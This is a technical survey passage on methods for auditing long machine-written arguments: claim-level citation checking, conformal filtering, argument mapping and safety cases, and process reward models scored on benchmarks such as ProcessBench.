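Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when the evidence is aligned to each sub-claim. The score of 0.627 with aligned evidence and human labels supports this, but the 0.549 without those labels suggests that alignment isn't enough, since the model did slightly better with the whole rumour. The gain therefore came from a setting in which people had already chosen the evidence and judged every part, and the model only had to combine the parts. With labels predicted by the same model, on a smaller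 test set, the score was 0.596 with aligned evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence, so aligned evidence does seem to limit the damage from wrong labels.

Two other collections had neither human labels nor aligned evidence, and most overseers don't have them either. Splitting made no clear difference on a set of claims about COVID-19, and it lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688 on a large set covering many subjects.

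*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether the page an answer cites supports the claim attached to the citation. The main test used 928 citations to scanned documents such as letters, forms and reports. Of these, 318 were sound, and the team had deliberately introduced errors into the rest, for example by changing the page number or a figure. The standard system checks each claim whole, while a variant first splits the claim into separate facts and accepts it only if every fact passes. Checking claims whole was 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate, at about 93%, with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, although the difference with OpenAI's model could be due to chance.

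The gain came from the 203 claims that contained more than one fact, where checking the claim whole was 6.5 to 7.6 points more accurate than splitting it. The splitting variant marked only 52% to 62% of the sound claims in this group as supported, against 89% to 92% for the standard system. But it caught slightly more of the bad citations, 98.1% to 98.7% against 96.8% to 97.4%.

Dropping the split cut the false alarm rate on sound multi-fact claims from between 38% and 48% to about 10%, while the miss rate rose from between 1% and 2% to around 3%. Accuracy improved because false alarms fell by far more points than misses rose. But misses roughly doubled, so an overseer who worries much more about missing an error than about wasting an hour on checking could reasonably keep the split. The same tradeoff appeared with 1,909 errors that models had made on their own and people had confirmed. The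 standard system caught 97.3% to 98.6% of those errors, with false alarms on 5% to 12% of the sound claims in the sample. The splitting variant caught 98.6% to 99.4%, with false alarms on 11% to 20%.

The rule that every fact must pass lets small mistakes add up, but it can't fully explain the errors, as Qian and colleagues suggest it does. The variant wrongly flagged about 10% of true claims with one fact, 31% of those with two, and 79% of those with three or more. If each fact had an independent 10% chance of failing, the figures for two and three facts would be 19% and 27%. The system had little trouble with the same multi-fact claims when it checked them whole, so they can't be much harder in themselves. Presumably a fragment loses some of the context that would have helped match it to the page. The effect was worse with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, which reached 93% accuracy on whole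 claims and 86% on split ones.

Checking a claim whole took 2.8 model calls on average and cost 2.4 cents at list prices for Google's model. Splitting the claim first took 3.5 calls and cost 3.0 cents. For a text with 200 citations, the totals would be $4.80 and $6.00, a difference unlikely to determine which method to use.

AtomCite did badly on short answers whose wrong content came straight from the source. In a trial on 300 items from the HaluBench collection, its accuracy was 57.6%, against 75.3% for the same model asked directly whether the answer was right. The wrong answers passed the support check because their words were in the passage, but they didn't answer the question. This is a practical example of the fault in the argument about 97, in which the text misuses a supported claim.

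### Deleting claims until errors are rare

Another use of the claim list is to delete doubtful claims until the remaining text meets an error rate the user has chosen. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced this method, called *conformal filtering*, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). It needs a confidence score for every claim and a set of $n$ earlier answers whose claims have been labelled as supported or not.

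For each labelled answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim, when one deletes all claims scoring below it. Call it $S_i$. An answer whose false claims all have low scores gets a low $S_i$, and one with a confidently stated falsehood gets a high one. Now choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, sort the $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest, and take the one in position

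$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 labelled answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th. The final step deletes from each new answer every claim that scores below this threshold.

The guarantee assumes that the new answer is exchangeable with the labelled ones, so the threshold it would need is equally likely to fall at any of the $n+1$ possible ranks among theirs. The chance that the chosen threshold is high enough is then at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ limits the share of answers in which at least one unsupported claim remains, not the share of claims that are wrong.

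"The same sort of thing" is a strong condition, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. It roughly means that the new question could have come from the same pool as the labelled ones. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the guarantee may fail if the inputs change drastically. The guarantee is also an average over the pool, so a mix of easy and hard subjects can meet a 90% target overall while the hard subjects fall well short. The labels also have to be correct. An overseer with a novel argument from a new model will seldom have similar arguments that are already labelled.

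The method can discard a large share of a text's content. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested it on questions that a model answers after several rounds of searching. They used two small models from 2024 and three sets of 60 questions. They set the threshold on half of each set, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 100 ways of dividing the set. The ranges below cover the six combinations of model and question set.

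| | No filter | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claim left | 56–76% | 89–91% | 96–97% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with any claim left | 100% | 32–78% | 10–51% |

The filter meets its targets, but an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. On a set of real search queries answered by GPT-4o-mini, 96% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claims, against a target of 95%, but nine in ten of all filtered answers were blank. Of the answers that still had content, only 72% were free of unsupported claims.

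Some of this loss comes from the set-up. With 30 labelled answers and a 95% target, $k$ is 30, so the threshold is the highest of all the $S_i$, and one awkward question can set it for all the others. The confidence score was also weak, because it measured how closely a retrieved document resembled the question and the claim, and a false claim on the right topic can closely resemble a document. On the search queries, raising the target from 80% to 95% lowered the share of surviving claims that had support, from 87% to 82%. Better scores and stronger models should reduce the loss, but the method would still delete sound claims along with bad ones, and it doesn't tell an auditor which of the deleted claims were wrong.

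### Keeping a claim only with its support

Deleting claims one by one does particular harm to reasoning. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, using a school problem about points on a straight line. The model's solution wrote two expressions for the slope, set them equal, and later made an arithmetic error. An ordinary conformal filter removed the error, but it also removed the second expression and kept the line that began "Setting these equal". Every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer follow the solution.

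Their alternative, *coherent factuality*, applies to an ordered list of claims $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The list passes only if each $y_i$ is deducible from the claims before it, together with the question and agreed background knowledge. To enforce this, GPT-4o first draws a dependency graph of the claims. The filter then considers only sets that include every claim their members depend on, so removing a step also removes whatever depends on it. It sets its threshold in the same way as before.

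The method reached 90% coherent factuality on competition mathematics and a second collection of reasoning problems while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. Filters that ignored the graph missed the target under this stricter definition. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the approach to scientific writing.

The guarantee now depends on the graph as well as on the labels and the pool of questions. Rubin-Toles and colleagues say they cannot ensure that GPT-4o's graphs are valid, although the graphs worked well enough in their tests. They also leave "deducible" undefined because it depends on the reader, so human annotators had to decide which claims were deducible. A claim can also be deducible without following from the reason given for it. An annotator who knows that 97 has no divisors other than 1 and itself could accept the last line of the argument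 above on that basis, and the faulty inference would pass.

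## Drawing the structure of an argument

An argument map is a diagram of an argument's claims, the reasons for and against them, and the premises each inference needs. It shows how the claims support one another, which a list of claims leaves out. Unlike a dependency graph, it includes premises the author relied on but did not state. Lawyers, philosophy teachers and safety engineers developed the technique, so most of the evidence about it comes from arguments outside mathematics.

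### How to draw a map

The mapper writes the conclusion at the top and puts the reasons for it, and any objections to it, underneath. Each reason may need reasons of its own, so the map grows downwards until it reaches claims the author takes as given. *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004) gives the example "Socrates is mortal because Socrates is human". The inference also needs the premise "All humans are mortal", which the mapper adds in brackets to show that it wasn't in the text.

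These two premises support the conclusion only together, so they form a single reason and share one arrow. Two separate arrows would wrongly imply that the conclusion still had some support if either premise failed. Twardy's students made this mistake more than any other. An auditor who makes it will misjudge which steps the conclusion depends on.

Twardy describes two rules, devised by Neil Thomason, for finding missing premises. Under the Rabbit Rule, every meaningful term in a conclusion must appear in each reason for it, so a conclusion about rabbits needs a premise about rabbits. Under the Holding Hands Rule, every meaningful term in a premise must also appear in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason. In the Socrates example, "mortal" appears only in the conclusion and "human" only in the stated premise, so the missing premise must mention both.

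The rules only compare words, so they can't detect when a word changes its meaning. Twardy's example is the argument that nothing is better than steak, and a crust of bread is better than nothing, so a crust of bread is better than steak. This argument passes both rules. A long analysis that uses a technical term in two senses could pass too.

In the early twentieth century, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore drew charts of this kind to show how the evidence in a court case bore on what each side had to prove. Lawyers had largely forgotten them by the 1960s. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term *warrant* for the general rule that connects evidence to a claim. The unstated rule behind the earlier argument about 97 is a warrant. Toulmin's model also includes rebuttals, the circumstances in which the warrant doesn't apply. Redrawing a map on paper is tedious, so mapping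 became practical for ordinary classes only with software such as Reason!Able, which Tim van Gelder developed at the University of Melbourne.

### A flawed argument as a map

Here is an invented argument for the reservoir discussed earlier:

> The city should build the reservoir. The water table fell by two metres last year, and the city's wells reach only 20 metres below it, so they will be dry within ten years. The paper mill also depends on those wells, and if it closes, 400 people will lose their jobs.

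The argument seems to offer two independent reasons, one about water and one about jobs. In the map below, square brackets mark the unstated premises, and semicolons separate premises that work together.

- The city should build the reservoir.
  - *Because* the wells will be dry within ten years; [the city has no better way to replace their water].
    - *Because* the water table fell by two metres last year; the wells reach 20 metres below it; [the water table will keep falling by two metres a year].
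  - *Because* the mill will close and 400 people will lose their jobs; [the reservoir would keep the mill open].
    - *Because* the mill depends on the wells; the wells will be dry within ten years.

The Rabbit Rule helps find the most important unstated premise. The claim about the wells is about the next ten years, but the stated premises describe only last year and the present. If last year was a drought and the water table normally falls 20 centimetres a year, the wells have about a century left, even if every stated premise is true.

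The map also shows that both reasons depend on the claim that the wells will soon be dry, so a reader who doubts the step to that claim can't rely on the reason about jobs instead. This is easy to miss in the prose, where the word "also" makes the second reason sound separate.

Drawing the map has turned a doubtful inference into a claim that a person or a model can check against a source. Someone still has to look up the measurements for earlier years to judge whether the water table will keep falling so fast.

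Mapping is slow. Twardy estimates that a newcomer needs at least half an hour to map two paragraphs with any confidence. At that rate, a 180-paragraph report would take 45 hours. Twardy himself took over an hour to map an argument by David Hume that he already knew well. Few overseers could map a whole report, though they might map the page or two on which the conclusion depends.

A mapper can also introduce errors. When Twardy's students mapped a text about bias, they often supplied the premise "People see what they expect", which he thought was too strong for the author to have meant. An objection to such a premise would be a false alarm, because the premise came from the mapper rather than the author.

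### Safety cases

Engineers have used structured arguments of this kind for decades. An *assurance case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a requirement such as safety or security. A *safety case* is an assurance case about safety, and a regulator may have to accept it before anyone can use the system. These documents can be as long as the machine-written arguments that overseers now face. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

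*Goal Structuring Notation*, or GSN, is the most widely used way to draw an assurance case. A rectangle contains a *goal*, which is a claim. A parallelogram contains a *strategy*, which explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and a circle contains a *solution*, which points to evidence such as a test report. Other symbols record assumptions, justifications and the context in which a claim applies. A hollow diamond marks a goal or strategy that isn't fully developed. For example, a published safety case for a medical infusion pump includes the goal "Overinfusion is mitigated" with nothing underneath it. A reader can see that gap at once in a diagram but could easily miss it in a long document.

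An argument can still be unsound after its structure is drawn. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. Two of the researchers read each case independently and then agreed on which of their objections were justified.

| Safety case | Material reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Faults after discussion |
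|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of bulleted text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Only four of the 29 faults in the first case, and four of the 14 in the third, appear in both reviewers' lists. Part of the difference arose because the first case repeated one bad inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few, while reviewer B marked every instance. But each reviewer also found two ambiguous passages in that case, and all four were different.

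One of the serious faults was in the third safety case, which covered Europe's airspace region by region but left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Greenwell and colleagues call this *fallacious composition*, inferring that a whole system has a property because its parts do. A diagram that divides a system into parts may encourage this mistake, since it has no box for the interactions between the parts unless someone adds one.

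The reviewers' miss rate is unknown because nobody had a complete list of the faults. They were not experts in aviation or nuclear waste, and they judged the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe. The team used this exercise and five existing lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33, in eight groups so that a reviewer can look up the ones likely to occur in a given kind of argument. The list is less useful for proofs because the team left out fallacies of formal deduction, reasoning that software can check purely deductive arguments. They planned trials to test whether the list helps reviewers spot bad arguments, but the paper reports no results from them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) covers a wider class of problem, *defeaters*, which include counter-evidence as well as errors of logic.

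### Whether a tidy diagram flatters a weak argument

A neat diagram can make a weak argument look strong. In the safety case about flying aircraft closer together, four premises are drawn under the claim that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Only one of them bears on that claim. The other three state that various parts of the training programme have been specified, which is no reason to think the design is valid. A hurried reviewer would see a claim with four supports. Yu and colleagues repeat a warning from the GSN standard that reviewers of large cases may end up checking the presentation instead of the argument. Graydon and Lehman (2025) put the complaint more bluntly, writing "A Safety Argument is Not a Big Tree" in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a set of NASA slides.

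Defenders of diagrams can reply that a diagram gives critics something definite to attack. GSN's *dialectic extension* lets a critic attach a challenge to any part of the argument and mark the parts that the challenge defeats. A *rebuttal* argues directly against a claim, while an *undercutting* challenge can accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim. "Last year was a drought" undercuts the argument for the reservoir because the measurements could be correct and still not support the forecast drawn from them.

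This seems a reasonable reply, as long as somebody other than the author is looking for challenges. If a diagram has no challenges on it, the argument may be good, or nobody may have tried to find faults in it. Greenwell and colleagues' results don't settle whether diagrams expose bad reasoning. The reviewers found far more faults per page in the two diagrams than in the bulleted text. But both diagrams came from preliminary safety cases, and the reviewers thought the bulleted waste-store argument was the most convincing of the three, so the arguments in the diagrams may have been worse to begin with.

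### What learning to map does for readers

Twardy had been sceptical of van Gelder's mapping course. He and his colleagues at Monash University accepted a challenge to compare their students' progress with that of van Gelder's students, who improved more. Twardy then taught the Melbourne course himself, to a class of about 135, to see whether it would work without its founder.

The students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the beginning and end of the semester. They improved by 0.72 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), compared with about 0.8 in van Gelder's own classes. Twardy puts the typical gain from other critical-thinking courses at about 0.3, and the gain from the first year of university at 0.34. His study had no control group, so these comparisons rely on results from other classes, with different teachers and students.

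In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) compared 105 Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar in mapping philosophy papers with 56 who did not. Both groups took the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, at the beginning and the end. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also scored essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a lecture course. The seminar students scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, but with so few essays the confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48.

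The LSAT result is probably the more impressive of the two, even though the studies' effect sizes are almost identical. Cullen and colleagues report that when students in other studies took both tests, the effect was about a third as large on the LSAT. By that ratio, Twardy's effect size of 0.72 would be about 0.24 on the LSAT.

It's less clear how much of the Princeton gain came from drawing maps. The researchers could not assign students to the seminar at random, although many in the control group had wanted to take it. Seminar students also spent over five hours a week on exercises and received detailed feedback, while the control group had no special training in analysing arguments. Many kinds of teaching can help. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 117 studies of college teaching in critical thinking, which found a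 generally positive effect that varied a lot between courses. A fairer test of mapping would give the control group equally intensive practice with prose.

Neither study measured error detection or planted errors for students to find, which is the bigger limitation for auditing. A higher total on a reasoning test doesn't measure a student's miss rate or false alarm rate on a long text. The essay scores are somewhat more relevant, because seminar students presented other people's arguments more accurately, and an auditor who misreads an argument will probably object to things it doesn't contain.

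### Maps drawn by language models

The 45-hour estimate would matter much less if models could draw reliable maps, and they do well on short texts. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the claims in a text, picks out the main conclusion, searches for each claim's premises and then suggests unstated ones. It was tested with OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5, on 42 textbook arguments averaging 332 characters. The system found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and 73% of the claims and premises that the textbook's author had marked. Where at least two of its claims matched the author's, it got 81% of the links between those claims right.

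Results were far worse on longer student essays, where a simplified version of the system scored 0.4 out of 100 for finding links, on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious links. The score was so low in large part because the system got no credit unless it marked exactly the same words as the human annotators. When the researchers supplied the correct claims, the score rose to 22.9, still well below the 55.7 that an older system trained for the task scored without that help. Newer models would probably do better, but the essays are much shorter than a 200-step analysis, and an auditor can't supply the correct claims in advance.

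A model that maps an argument may also leave out the error that an auditor is looking for. Pirozelli and colleagues' system doesn't allow loops, so when two claims support each other, it merges them into one. That keeps the map readable but could hide a circular argument.

*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) warns that an automatic map of an argument is incomplete and possibly misleading if it leaves out unstated premises. But a model that adds whatever premise an inference needs may repair a bad argument. The instructions for judging maps in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) therefore say that a faithful map should keep the original's gaps and add a linking premise only if the text clearly implies it.

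*ReviewScore* (2025) rebuilds every argument, adding premises where needed so that the conclusion follows. A model translates the rebuilt argument into formal logic, a program checks that it is valid, and another model checks that it still represents the original. An invalid inference in the original should then show up as a dubious added premise. This can work for an audit if the added premises are easy to see and someone judges whether they are true.

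Software can check part of a map's structure without a model. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, took maps of 112 short texts and planted defects such as a missing field, a link to a claim that doesn't exist, or a loop of claims supporting each other. A reviewer built on Gemini 3.7 Flash caught 93% to 100% of the defects on all three attempts, depending on the type of defect, but it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct maps. An ordinary program found every defect with no false alarms, and took about a millisecond per map, while the reviewer took nearly three seconds. The maps had only three to ten claims each, and all the defects except the loops were clerical errors. A map of a bad argument can still pass all of these checks.

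Models can also write assurance cases from scratch. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had a model search a company's documents and produce 70 security arguments for a wildfire monitoring system. About 86% of the pieces of evidence included a reference to a document. The references make the evidence easier to trace, but they don't show that the documents support the claims. A separate program for judging support was 88% accurate on a test of at most 30 pairs of statements, so the figure is based on only three or four mistakes.

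This may not save much labour. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments, six of which gave cost as a motive. They concluded that none had shown the models to be effective, partly because the tests used small academic examples that may have been in the training data. They also argue that the expensive part of an assurance case is the thinking, so automating the writing may save little more than typing. The models have improved a great deal since, but a person still has to check the map against the text, and how long that takes has to be measured.

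No published study appears to have measured how much time maps save when people or models audit long machine-written arguments, or how many errors they miss when using maps. A useful experiment would plant errors in reports of a few hundred steps, give half the readers a map, and record how many errors each group found, how many sound steps they flagged and how long they took.

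## Scoring each reasoning step with a trained model

A *process reward model* scores each step in a piece of reasoning from 0 to 1, roughly the chance that the reasoning is still sound at that point. Developers built these models to train other models and to choose among many attempts at the same problem. An auditor can also use one to look for the first error in a finished argument, which takes far less work than drawing a map of the argument. But the evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics, mostly from solutions of fewer than 15 steps.

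### How a scorer is built

Developers start with a large set of worked solutions and divide each into steps, usually at blank lines. Models use blank lines inconsistently, so *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of error-finding, used a language model to move the breaks until each step held one complete piece of reasoning.

Each step then needs a label. As before, $y_t = 1$ if the first $t$ steps contain an error, and $y_t = 0$ if they don't. The developers attach a small classifier to a language model and train the two together, so that they produce a score $r_t$ at the end of each step from the text up to that point. For a solution of $T$ steps, training reduces the *cross-entropy loss*

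$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ (1-y_t)\log r_t + y_t \log(1-r_t) \right].$$

Only one of the two terms applies to any given step. If the text so far is sound, the step adds $-\log r_t$ to the loss, which is small when the score is high. If the text contains an error, the step adds $-\log(1-r_t)$, which rises from 0.69 at a score of 0.5 to 4.6 at a score of 0.99, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

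To check a new argument, the auditor picks a threshold and flags the first step that scores below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5, an arbitrary value. A higher threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that their scorer rated steps slightly too highly, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if its estimated chance of being bad was above 20%.

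### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, also produced the best-known set of human labels, PRM800K. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

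The team mostly gave the labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current scorer, because the scorer must have failed to detect an error in each. In a simulation where a large scorer replaced the labellers, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

Human labels are expensive, and fewer people are qualified to label harder mathematics. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise and gave them reference solutions. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions to be labeled, nearly all because no three of up to five annotators agreed on where the first error was, or whether there was one.

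### Labels from repeated completion

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with a model that finishes the solution. From the end of a step, the model writes $N$ completions, and a program compares their final answers with the known correct one. A *hard* label counts the step as good if at least one completion gets the right answer, while a *soft* label is the share of completions that do. The team labelled roughly 440,000 solutions this way, with eight completions per step.

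The method can give a bad step a good label. Suppose a solution claims that $17 \times 6 = 112$, when the product is 102. Seven of the eight completions use 112 and get the wrong answer, while the eighth corrects the error and gets the right one. The step's hard label is therefore "good". Its soft label is 0.125, which is better but still gives the false step some credit.

If each completion has a chance $q$ of repairing the error, the hard label is wrong with probability

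$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

With $q = 0.1$, that is 34% for four completions and 57% for eight, so sampling more completions makes the hard labels of bad steps less accurate. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and became less accurate as they added more completions.

Good steps can also get bad labels. If a good step belongs to a hard problem that the model finishes correctly only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail about 66% of the time.

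On harder problems the labels are much less reliable. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human ones on part of PRM800K. The hard labels were 61% to 67% accurate across seven completion models, and larger models did not do better. The team then used another model to find completions that explicitly corrected the step, and counted those as failures. This raised accuracy to between 67% and 71%, so about three labels in ten were still wrong.

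Flawed labels also make the trained scorer worse. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. On roughly the hardest quarter of ProcessBench, the version trained on human labels found the first error in 30% of flawed solutions and passed 86% of sound ones. The version trained on completion labels scored 12% and 54%, despite having more than three times as many examples. Training on labels from a larger model that judged each step directly gave 22% and 95%. Completion labels probably do worse because they measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct.

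Labelling steps by completion also takes a lot of computation. With eight completions per step, a 200-step solution needs 1,600. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that needs far fewer if the solution is known to be wrong. The search tests the middle step first, then moves to the later half if the completions succeed or the earlier half if they fail. This takes about eight tests, or 64 completions, but one wrong label sends the search to the wrong half.

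The method also needs problems with known final answers. Jia and colleagues avoid completions but have the same requirement, because they train a scorer only on whether each solution's final answer was right. Neither approach can therefore produce training labels from new proofs or policy analyses. Jia and colleagues combine the estimated error chances for all of a solution's prefixes, giving the highest ones the most weight, and train the result to match the outcome. When they used only the highest estimate, the scorer learned to judge the complete solution and gave meaningless values for the earlier prefixes.

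### Labels from a proof assistant

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, software that checks every inference in a formal proof, to label proof steps. A language model writes a proof in ordinary prose and pairs each step with a formal version, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. Lean checks the formal steps in order. Steps before the first failure are labelled "correct", and the failing step and everything after it are labelled "incorrect". A second model discards failures that come only from the formal code. This method produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, an average of 14 per proof, without human labelling.

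The labels on accepted proofs look good. In a blind audit before the final filtering, another model disputed only one of 52. The labels on rejected proofs are much noisier, since the same model found no error in 20 of 47. The researchers traced much of the problem to steps that were mathematically sound but failed in Lean, and removed the categories of failure where this was most common. Even in the two largest categories they kept, the auditing model judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. The model could be wrong about some of those, but "checked by Lean" is clearly too strong a description of the negative labels.

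An earlier project, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), also took labels from formal tools, but for more formal material such as logic problems. LeanPRM's scorers read only prose. They also differ from the usual design in that they write out their reasoning before labelling the steps, and they learn from a reward instead of the loss above. For a flawed proof, most of that reward depends on

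$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the scorer labels correct and $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Calling every step correct makes $R_i$ zero, and calling every step incorrect usually makes $R_c$ zero, so the scorer can't earn this part of the reward with either shortcut.

### Turning step scores into one verdict

An overseer may want a single score for an argument, perhaps to decide which of 50 reports to read first. The way of combining the step scores then matters a great deal, especially for long arguments. If 100 steps each score 0.98, their product is about 0.13, while the lowest score is still 0.98. These made-up cases show how the usual methods differ:

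| Step scores | Product | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps at 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 99 steps at 0.98, one at 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 300 steps at 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The suspicious step barely changes the average. It lowers the product noticeably, but the product is lowest for the 300-step argument, although no step in it looks suspicious. Using the lowest score identifies the right argument here, but the result depends entirely on one step's score, and a long sound argument has more chances to contain a step that the model scores wrongly.

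Multiplying is correct if each score is the chance that a step is right given that everything before it was right. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build a scorer around this idea. If $h_t$ is the chance that the first error occurs at step $t$, given no earlier error, then the chance that the whole argument is free of errors is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

On this reading, if each of 100 steps scores 0.98, the probability that they are all correct is 0.13. But many scorers estimate the probability that the text so far contains no errors, and those scores shouldn't be multiplied. Suppose such a scorer assigns a 10% chance of error to step 10 and no chance of error to any other step. It should give 0.9 at every step from 10 to 100. The product of those scores is below 0.0001, but the probability that the whole text is correct is 0.9, which is the final score.

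Multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one made little difference on short solutions. When Lightman and colleagues used scores to choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, they solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the lowest score. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses the average to select training examples because one badly scored step affects it less. That is a reason for an auditor to avoid the average, since it can hide the single bad step they are looking for.

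### ProcessBench and the effect of difficulty

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems that range from grade-school to Olympiad level. A checker has to name the first error or say that there is none. Its score combines $a$, the share of flawed solutions where it names the right step, with $b$, the share of sound solutions that it passes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. If $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$, it is 0.72, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.75. The difference is larger when the two accuracies are further apart. A checker that never flags anything has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so it scores 0 instead of 0.5. Elsewhere, $F_1$ usually means a combination of precision and recall. The false alarm rate on whole arguments is $1-b$. The miss rate can be lower than $1-a$, because a checker that flags the wrong step of a flawed solution has still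 rejected the solution, even though $a$ counts this as a failure.

The figures below are for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scorer released by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. They trained it only on examples where completion and a judging model agreed on where the error was. Xie and colleagues list its accuracy on each part of ProcessBench.

| Problems | Average steps in flawed solutions | First error found | Sound solutions passed | $F_1$ (out of 100) |
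|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.3 | 72.0% | 96.4% | 82.4 |
| MATH (competition) | 6.8 | 68.0% | 90.4% | 77.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 55.7% | 85.5% | 67.5 |
| Omni-MATH (mostly Olympiad) | 8.6 | 55.2% | 83.0% | 66.3 |

Both accuracies fall as the problems get harder. Harder problems also have longer solutions, so we can't tell from this how much of the fall is due to length. Other scorers do worse on the hard problems, and some drop sharply. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 70.8 on grade-school problems to 21.0 on Omni-MATH.

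A correct answer is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. Among solutions that reached the correct answer, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for the harder Omni-MATH. This is another reason to distrust completion labels, which use a correct answer as evidence that the steps were correct.

Even the longest of these solutions are short compared with the arguments in a real audit. The model passed 83% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, but these average only 7.4 steps. If false alarms are independent, it flags about 2.5% of sound steps, slightly more than the imaginary checker that rejected nearly every sound 200-step argument. At that rate, the first false alarm would come after about 40 steps on average, so a rule that flags only the first low score could miss a real error further down. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests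 that an auditor of a long argument should examine all the lowest-scoring steps rather than stop at the first low score.

### Scores from October 2026

In the newest comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave the same instructions to small scorers trained in different ways and to four commercial models with no special training.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | PRMBench | LeanPRM-Bench |
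|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 43.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 72.8 | 47.4 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 47.1 | 75.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 48.6 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 48.6 | 78.3 |

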